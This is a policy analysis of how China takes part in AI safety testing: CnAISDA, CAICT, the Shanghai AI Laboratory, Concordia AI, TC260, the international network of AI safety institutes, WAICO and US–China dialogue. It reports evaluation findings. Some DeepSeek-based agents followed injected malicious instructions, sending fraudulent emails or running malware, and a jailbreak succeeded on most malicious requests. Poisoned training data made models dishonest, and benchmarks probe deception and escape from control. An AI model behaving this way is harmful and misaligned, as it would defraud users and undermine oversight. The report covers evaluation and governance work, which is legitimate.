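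Beijing gave up little by tolerating the meeting and its statement, though. The meeting brought famous scientists to Shanghai just before a conference that the government uses to promote Chinese AI, and the statement placed no duties on anyone. The evidence that Beijing has adopted the statement's requests is much weaker. Since 2024, Chinese leaders have talked more about loss of control, and the 2025 action plan supports shared testing. But the measures that Concordia AI lists don't include the requests that would constrain China most, which are compulsory outside assessment and red lines that other countries can verify.

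A sceptic would say that the organisers invited people who already agreed with them and would have signed regardless of what Beijing intended. The list gives this view some support. Seven of the 15 signatories from Chinese institutions had signed an earlier IDAIS statement, and at least five worked at Tsinghua. According to Tsinghua AIR, only some participants signed at the first dialogue, so the published names leave out anyone who had doubts. Three of the Shanghai signatories, Xu, Pan and Tian, also appear in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which suggests that a fairly small group attends many of these meetings.

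Selection explains the professors' signatures well but those of CAICT's Wei and Hu less well. Neither had signed any of the three earlier statements, and both have more to lose than a tenured academic if they misjudge official opinion. Their signatures are modest evidence that people close to the industry ministry support more testing. They are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because CAICT evaluates models and would benefit from compulsory tests even if China never accepted a legal limit.

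## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and who tests models in China?

The Shanghai Consensus committed only its signatories, but many of the Chinese ones work at institutions that belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which claims to represent China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. That claim puts it at degree 3 on the scale of engagement. CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself, but some of its member institutions do, as does Concordia AI.

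### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The organisers counted more than 60 experts at the event, including Max Tegmark and people from the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

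Eight institutions founded the association:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the government think tank CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng is a professor
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

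*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, gives the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins. It traces the association to a small group of well-connected scientists and policy experts who wanted a Chinese counterpart to the institutes that Britain and the United States opened in November 2023. By the second half of 2024, several groups were competing for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to belong to China's official one. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose a winner, although the coalition left out the new Beijing institute, which Zeng directs.

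CCID stands out among the members because it mostly provides services to government and industry and had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or that it may represent industrial development alongside members more concerned with safety. The association's Chinese name also puts development before safety, unlike its English name.

At the launch, CnAISDA circulated six proposals for international cooperation. It called for the United Nations to be the main forum for consultation, for AI safety institutes to share best practices alongside it, and for scientific agreement on red lines. The English text also proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could do catastrophic or existential harm. The Chinese text proposes early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference may just be loose translation, but a treaty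 that limits capabilities would need thresholds, and a reader of the Chinese text would not know that CnAISDA had proposed any.

### Who leads it, and who in government supports it?

CnAISDA did not name a director. On the eve of the launch, DigiChina found that the association's website listed ten experts without explaining their roles. The site gave Tsinghua's phone number and address. Three people at Tsinghua stand out in the Carnegie study: Xue, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Fu did not appear on the website but became the association's main public advocate. In the South China Morning Post the day after the launch, she called on the leading AI powers to protect cooperation on catastrophic risks from their wider rivalry. She also disputed Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open-source models, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect.

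All three later signed the Shanghai Consensus, so CnAISDA mostly gives an official platform to people who were already talking to Western scientists.

The organisers said in Paris that CnAISDA had the government's support. Singer and colleagues judged the claim credible but could not establish which department was behind it, though they thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning ministry. A month after they published, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's centre for innovation-driven development, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation of the government's support.

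Huo's statement is consistent with the guess about the NDRC, but it doesn't make clear whether support means money, a mandate to negotiate or only permission. Foreign governments would need to know which, because an association permitted to speak for China may still lack the power to make commitments on its behalf.

### How it compares with the British and American institutes

Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

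| | CnAISDA | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Coalition of eight institutions; unclear place in the state | Government body | Government body in the Department of Commerce |
| Main work | Representing China abroad and advising the government | Testing models, research, international work | Testing models, standards, international work |
| Staff and budget | No separate staff or budget visible in 2025 | More than 100 full-time staff; £50 million a year | Funded through the Department of Commerce |
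| Access to models | None of its own that is publicly known | From companies, which cooperate voluntarily | From companies, which cooperate voluntarily |

The British institute has the staff and access to track the same skills over several years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. The institute also tracks models' skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. CnAISDA has published nothing comparable under its own name.

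The United States has since widened the government's access to models. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework under which companies can submit a new model for up to 30 days of government review before release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. The review focuses on hacking abilities and is officially voluntary, but *AISN 79* notes that the government has restricted access to advanced models before and might make the review compulsory in practice. Officials briefed the companies in private and do not plan to publish the details, so if Chinese officials asked how American testing works, they would be asking for information that Washington is withholding from its own public.

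Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so CnAISDA's loose structure is not in itself a sign that China takes safety lightly. Its founders emphasised catastrophic risks, which makes it closer in that respect to the British original than the French and Indian institutes, whose governments did not mention loss of control when they announced them. The more important difference is in what the bodies do. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function in 2025 was to represent China abroad, and they saw few signs that it would take on domestic work such as evaluations.

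### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

The association's first major public activity after its launch was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The conference had never before devoted a main session to safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The warning mattered more than one from a professor would have, because CAICT tests models and advises the industry ministry.

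CnAISDA also released the new version of the Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments at the session. Five companies joined, namely the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of advanced models. CAICT and its industry alliance published summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company.

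Singer and colleagues had called the 2025 conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. CnAISDA gained a prominent place on the programme and an official's endorsement, but the obligations on companies remained voluntary.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door workshop on evaluations, standards and cooperation during the next World AI Conference. More than 70 people took part, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of advanced models. He said that trust depends on open methods, shared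 standards and reproducible tests. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a framework for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should play. The second topic suggests CnAISDA's role was still unsettled 17 months after its launch. According to the Tsinghua account, the association will continue to advance research on evaluating frontier models, which is a broader ambition than representing China abroad. But the work shown in July came from its members.

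Of CnAISDA's known activities, the workshop is the most relevant to testing. Chinese academics explained their methods in person to a mixed audience that included foreign guests, some of them diplomats. This still falls short of degree 4, which requires officials on both sides to exchange methods.

### CAICT: a wide benchmark and narrow results

CAICT has the best claim to be China's official tester. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Version 2.0 adds tests for particular industries, such as energy and finance, and for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It also adds a section on frontier safety, which, according to AI Safety in China, covers whether a model is self-aware, deceives people, could escape human control, or helps with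 misuse in dangerous fields.

These subjects overlap considerably with what the British and American institutes study, but CAICT has been slower to publish results on them. The first version of the benchmark included items on whether models seek power or show hostility to humanity, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In 2025, though, CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and on the safety of models that write code. All 15 models in the hallucination test hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time.

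The first results from 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other personal devices. CAICT found that the agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the full set of frontier risks and publish the results.

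CAICT's recruitment process also limits what outsiders can learn, because companies that expect to do badly can stay away. Companies register their models for assessment, and CAICT runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates and announces results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In the past, CAICT has published results without naming the models. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents foreign institutes from checking the scores by running the same tests on the same models.

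### Shanghai AI Laboratory: yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more about dangerous capabilities than CAICT. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into a framework for managing severe risks. It covers seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

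Evaluators using the framework check whether a model has crossed a yellow line or a red line. A yellow line is an early warning. If a model crosses it, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict how people can use the model. A red line marks an intolerable danger, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested 18 leading models in 2025 and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. In later work it found that bad data making up 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data was enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

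A foreign evaluator would find much of this familiar, because several American companies also define levels of danger and specify what they will do when a model reaches them. The laboratory publishes its results, so another team could dispute where it has drawn its lines. But it also builds its own models, including one trained to reason about safety, so it is not a purely independent tester. It also cannot force a company to obey a red line.

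Other Chinese institutions also test models, including BAAI and, apparently, Zeng's Beijing institute. Singer and colleagues caution that it is sometimes hard to tell what Chinese evaluations involve, let alone how good they are. Some evaluations focus on political content that the government considers harmful, and these would be of little use in a joint test of weapons risks.

### Concordia AI's independent monitoring

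Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeats its tests to track risks over time. It tests Chinese and American models for risks in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area it calculates a risk index, which rises as models become more capable and falls as their safeguards improve.

In the platform's report for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas: by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, it rose early and then fell, at least for hacking.

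In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that increase could come from new tests in the second version, so it can't be read as a direct continuation of the 2025 percentages.

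Concordia AI is independent of the companies it tests, and its willingness to rate Chinese models as riskier than American ones makes its results more credible. However, it is small and has no official mandate. It also co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework with the laboratory, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

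### The standards committee

Testing has more influence when developers have to meet a common standard. In China, a national cybersecurity committee known as TC260 is the main body that writes AI safety standards. In March 2026 it set up WG9, a working group on AI safety. Previously, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies did most of this work.

Zhou Bowen chairs WG9. Its vice-chairs come from four organisations: CAICT, China's emergency response team for cyberattacks, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Wei Kai, the vice-chair from CAICT, signed the Shanghai Consensus. The group thus includes both people who engage with foreign scientists and people from the police and cybersecurity agencies, who may be more cautious about showing outsiders how China tests for hacking.

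At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for stronger international cooperation and suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. That would be mutual recognition, or degree 6 on the scale. It was a suggestion from a chair to his own group, and similar language had already appeared in the action plan from the 2025 World AI Conference. Four days later, TC260 published six priorities for the year:

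- classifying AI applications by how much security they need
- assessing how mature organisations' security capabilities are
- AI services that imitate people
- agents
- safeguards that restrict a model's behaviour
- data security and personal information

The group has been working on domestic standards rather than mutual recognition, which was not on the list. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai on 12–13 May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a separate report that proposed eight standards for agent security, including one that would cover testing and evaluation. If China adopts that standard, foreign evaluators will have a published Chinese method to compare with their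 own, whether or not Beijing joins any exchange.

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, with help from two of the regulator's affiliated institutions, other research bodies and companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version's acknowledgements included Alibaba, Huawei and many of the country's most influential technical organisations, and thought that version could become a foundation for later policy.

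The preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to accelerate its own progress as models learn to improve themselves, and it urges people to watch whether the technology develops faster than humans can foresee or control. One of the framework's five principles is now about preventing loss of control, and a long appendix covers agents. The framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority, so concern about runaway AI has not displaced the government's economic goals.

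The framework is not binding. In an interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. Wen also expected companies that follow it to win users' trust. Such guidance can matter a good deal, because a company may not want to explain to its regulator why it ignored it. But the framework gives foreigners no right to see how a Chinese model performed, and China can change it every September, as it has so far.

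### What foreigners learn without asking

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign evaluators can download and test the models without China's cooperation. CAISI did this with three DeepSeek models, comparing them with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic in an evaluation published in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

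The gap in safeguards was much wider. In one set of tests, CAISI's evaluators gave agents a task and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Some of the R1-0528 agents sent fraudulent emails or ran malware in a simulation. In another test, the evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

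These numbers describe models from 2025, and Chinese companies have released more capable ones since. CAISI also has a national interest in the comparison. It belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and it measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives as well as how safe they were. But Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and used different tests, also rated leading American models as lower-risk than several Chinese ones in a report from the same autumn. National bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the American and Chinese models' results.

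Testing from a distance has limits that better methods cannot remove. CAISI can test a model only after a Chinese company releases it, when anyone else can download it too. It cannot test a model as thoroughly if the developer keeps the weights private, and it learns little about what the company checked before release. To overcome these limits, CAISI would need a partner in China.

### Is there a partner for an exchange or a joint test?

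China has institutions that could take part in an exchange of testing methods (degree 4). CAICT is the most obvious choice because it answers to a ministry, runs regular assessments and has a new benchmark that covers several of the dangers American evaluators study. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more on the most severe risks. Both belong to CnAISDA, which could bring them into the same talks. Singer and colleagues thought a single point of contact would be useful even if it added no testing capacity.

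It is less clear who would have authority to decide what to share. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, TC260 works under the internet regulator, and the official who vouched for CnAISDA came from the NDRC. American officials could agree on an exchange with one of these bodies and find that another controls the tests they most want to see. If Beijing named a lead agency for the exchange and gave it authority over the others, that would be more informative than another workshop under CnAISDA's name.

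Much of what the two sides would need for degree 5, testing the same models, already exists. American and Chinese evaluators have each tested the other country's models. For a joint test, they would mainly have to agree on a model, the tasks, and which tools and how many attempts to allow. They could begin with the tests of malicious instructions that CAISI used on DeepSeek, which reveal far less than a test of weapons knowledge would. There is some precedent for technical work between a Chinese institution and a foreign partner, since Singapore has worked with BAAI to attack models in search of weaknesses.

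However, BAAI would be a difficult choice for the Americans because it is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. Members of Congress have also proposed limits on AI research with China. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to struggle to find foreign institutes willing to run joint tests, and the network of institutes had already formed without China. If the two countries do not reach degree 5, political reluctance and legal barriers are likelier reasons than a lack of Chinese evaluators.

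## Why is China outside the network of AI safety institutes?

Nine countries and the European Union have been running joint tests through the network of AI safety institutes since November 2024 without China, although China has evaluators who could take part. China may be absent because it does not want to cooperate on testing, or because the members do not want to cooperate with it. Only the first reason would help much in predicting whether China would accept limits on its own AI.

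### What the members do together

The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint testing exercises, the last in July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of AI testing infrastructure.

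The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a larger part on languages. A model that refuses to help with fraud in English may comply when asked in Telugu. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language tests, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The evaluators checked whether safeguards held, how good the refusals were and how reliably AI models could grade the answers. They found safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human reviewers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has sections on Mandarin and Cantonese, but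 no Chinese institution is among the participants.

The members tested AI agents in their third exercise, which they published at a meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others judged their behaviour, and human reviewers then assessed it themselves. Britain led separate cybersecurity tests, and the European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants cared more about problems of method than about the models' scores, as they explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

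The United States took no part in the third exercise and is not listed as a participant in the second's language tests. But it remained a member and hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where the network dropped "safety" from its name. Britain became coordinator at the same meeting, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

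Since then the members have focused on written guidance. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The document covers how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and make results comparable. Comparability matters most for a treaty that limits capabilities. The guidance is public, so CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could follow it without joining the network.

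### The same ten members

The member list that the British institute published in July 2026 is the same as the one from San Francisco. India, which has an institute and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, is not on it either. The network has therefore not admitted other new members while turning China away.

There is no public record of the members inviting a Chinese body to join, or of one applying or attending as an official observer. The closest China has come to taking part was when individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions in San Francisco. People from four member countries also attended CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026.

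### Did China have anyone to send?

The network first met three months before CnAISDA launched. DigiChina thought China's lack of an institute was at least part of the reason it could not formally join.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because members did not need a dedicated safety institute. The network's reports describe test participants as institutes and "government mandated offices". The EU takes part through an office of the European Commission. Beijing could have put forward CAICT. CnAISDA has also existed for almost two years without becoming a member.

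China may also have lacked an institute because it expected to be excluded from the network. DigiChina raised the possibility that officials delayed announcing one for fear of embarrassment if the network then did not invite it.

### Did the members keep it out?

According to DigiChina, observers speculated in private that the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners. The circumstantial evidence fits that explanation, since China's invitation to Bletchley had met fierce opposition and a year later the United States was hosting a meeting of mostly close allies. But China's absence from the Seoul commitment to build the network is ambiguous, because China could have declined to sign or never had the chance.

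A letter drafted by the State Department in 2026 suggests that the Trump administration would rather its partners stayed out of Chinese-led groups. The draft, addressed to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, warned them against "duplicative initiatives", according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. It did not name China, and the department had not sent it when the article appeared in August. The draft does not show why the Biden administration and nine partners formed the network without China in 2024.

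Security concerns may explain some of the exclusion. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold test data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, along with techniques for bypassing safeguards. Members that won't publish such material would be unlikely to want to share it with a rival state. DigiChina also expected the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 to harden opposition to Chinese membership.

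But much of the network's work is not sensitive. Chinese evaluators would have learned few secrets by checking whether a downloadable model refuses harmful requests in Malay, or by helping to write advice on keeping test records. Security concerns could justify excluding China from the hacking tests, but it could still take part in other work.

### Or does Beijing prefer other bodies?

China says it prefers to work through the United Nations. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu backed the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. The chair's statement from the 2026 World AI Conference also supports a central role for the UN and expresses concern about the "fragmentation of global AI governance" (reproduced in Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*).

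But Beijing has also worked outside the UN. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Seoul summit, and in Paris CnAISDA proposed that AI safety institutes share best practices alongside UN talks. In 2026 China launched its own AI organisation, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system. It is more accurate to say that Beijing prefers bodies it can help to shape. That preference might make it less eager to join a network that Britain coordinates and whose first guidance builds on an American document, but it is not evidence that China has refused to join.

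China was most likely outside the network in 2024 because it had no obvious candidate and the organisers had little wish to wait for one. The first reason has mostly gone since February 2025, but the members' reluctance remains. India's absence suggests that inertia may also play a part. DigiChina said in 2025 that the back story was unclear, and it still is.

### What a forecaster can take from the absence

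If the network's members kept China out, its absence is evidence about the members and, for forecasting a binding agreement, mainly about the United States. It is almost no evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits. The evidence about the United States is also dated, because a different administration helped found the network and the present one has opened its own AI dialogue with China.

A refused invitation would be much more informative. Members of the network take on no legal duty to limit their AI, and they publish much of what they learn together. A government that turned down even this would be unlikely to accept foreign checks on its most advanced models. The terms of the invitation would matter, though, because Beijing might reject an offer to observe without speaking if it looked like second-class status. That refusal would reveal little about its attitude to testing.

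Even if Beijing had stayed out of the network because it preferred to work through the UN, a treaty would still not be close. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

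### London and Singapore as go-betweens

China has contacts on AI with at least two members of the network. Chinese and British officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department led a delegation that included officials from the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The British officials came from the Foreign Office, the technology and business departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy.

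The people at the meeting could have arranged a good deal, but there is little sign that they did. *AI Safety in China #21*, which appeared soon afterwards, found no British account of the meeting and only a short Chinese one. According to the Chinese account, both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries and further exchanges. The account does not mention testing. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London had spoken of the need for risk testing, while complaining that some people in Britain applied the idea of national security too broadly. Britain may have raised frontier risks in Beijing, as it often does, but the newsletter could not confirm this.

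The dialogue was official (track 1), but it did not reach degree 4 because it did not include an exchange of testing methods. It could become more useful now that Britain coordinates the network. British officials could ask their Chinese counterparts whether CnAISDA wants to observe a network meeting, then pass the answer to the other members.

Singapore's contacts are more technical. Its institute helped lead all three joint exercises. Besides its work with BAAI, Singapore brought together more than 100 experts in April 2025 to set priorities for safety research. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang sat on the drafting committee. Singapore was also a founding member of Pax Silica, a US-led technology group, so it has worked with Chinese scientists while staying on the American side. If China and the network ever run a joint test, Singapore would be a natural host.

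These contacts can transfer knowledge, but they can't bind the United States. Even if a Chinese institute adopted every method it learned from Singapore, American evaluators would still have no right to see its results.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 while presenting the Global AI Governance Action Plan (Carnegie Endowment). On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (People's Daily, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

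The organisation formally exists but is not yet fully functioning. Its founding agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation operating, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). At that point the agreement needed two more ratifications.

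WAICO covers only civilian AI and does not test models. According to Magliveras, its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source development and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". Coordinating rules and standards could one day support shared tests, but the agreement does not provide for evaluations. The ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and building AI capacity in developing countries. China has promised about 5,000 training places through its existing partnerships with regional groups, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

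China ratified the agreement, a treaty about AI, less than four months after signing it, which shows that it can move quickly to accept legal obligations in this field. But the known obligations are light. Members pay annual contributions and can leave with a year's notice, and nothing in Magliveras's account would limit what they build. China also proposed the organisation and hosts it. Its ratification is therefore very weak evidence that it would accept limits negotiated with a rival.

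### One set of tests or two?

Some analysts expect WAICO to spread Chinese rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology (*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina). Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argued that training officials and setting technical standards gradually shape what countries regard as best practice (*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, CEIAS, 2026).

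Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European think tank CEIAS, was more doubtful about WAICO. She thought it looked mostly like a new framework for projects that China already ran with individual countries. She also thought standards might spread through the use of Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through official documents. A ministry that runs its services on a Chinese model and sends its staff to Shanghai for training may well end up using Chinese tests, even if WAICO never recommends any. But she said WAICO could encourage more rigorous safety testing of the Chinese models its members use.

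The two political groups do not yet have rival sets of tests, because WAICO has not produced any. The groups also overlap. Kenya belongs to both, according to the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and WAICO's council can admit non-members as observers. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference supports "mutual recognition of standards among countries". This general aim falls far short of accepting an American test report, but it would be odd for a government that wanted incompatible standards to endorse it.

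WAICO's first technical documents will be a better guide. If they draw on both the network's guidance and Chinese standards, evaluators in the two groups could compare results fairly easily. If WAICO adopts only Chinese tests and the United States presses its partners to avoid them, a worldwide agreement would become harder to monitor. An agreement between only the United States and China would be less affected, because just those two would need to settle on a method.

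### Which changes would be informative?

Observer status for CnAISDA would be a small step. It would give China an official presence at meetings that individual experts have already sat in on, without committing Beijing to anything. A forecaster would learn more about the members' attitude than about China's, especially if the United States had previously objected.

Chinese participation in a joint exercise would mean more, because it would bring China to degree 5, with evaluators from both sides testing the same models. How much it meant would depend on what was tested and who took part. Another language test on downloadable models would expose almost nothing. In a test of hacking ability, each side would see how hard the other pushes a model and which tools it uses, so taking part would require a real sacrifice. The United States would also have to take part. If Chinese evaluators joined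 British and Singaporean ones but the Americans sat out, as they did last time, the exercise would be little evidence about a US–China agreement.

Full membership would attract the most attention and would probably need American consent, so it would be evidence about both governments. But the American record shows that a country can be a member without joining the tests. If China joined and only meetings and shared guidance followed, that would be a weaker sign than a single hacking exercise in which American and Chinese evaluators worked together.

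## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about testing?

China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, and the United States did not take part in the network's last joint exercise. If the two countries are to compare testing methods, they will probably have to arrange it between themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected them to do so. As of early December, China had not publicly confirmed the plan, and there was no public sign that an exchange had begun.

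### One meeting, then a long gap

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats that statement as a result of the Geneva talks. The two governments did not hold another official session on AI until September 2026, 28 months after the first.

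Biden and Xi could agree on the nuclear principle without either country testing a model or showing the other how its command systems work. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested that other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, could join the statement, and that China and the United States could add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. Such procedures would bring the statement closer to something that evaluators could check.

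### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to open an AI dialogue but did not say what it would cover. Bessent ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that includes terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had earlier spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

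Bessent's aim would put pressure mainly on Chinese developers, because many of them let anyone download their models. A race to the top could include testing by both sides, which some Chinese academics were already proposing. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua listed technical exchanges on safety evaluation among the narrow areas where cooperation was realistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested sharing methods for evaluating and attacking models. But Cai also wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. These were personal views, but they show that Chinese academics were discussing an exchange six months before Bessent announced one.

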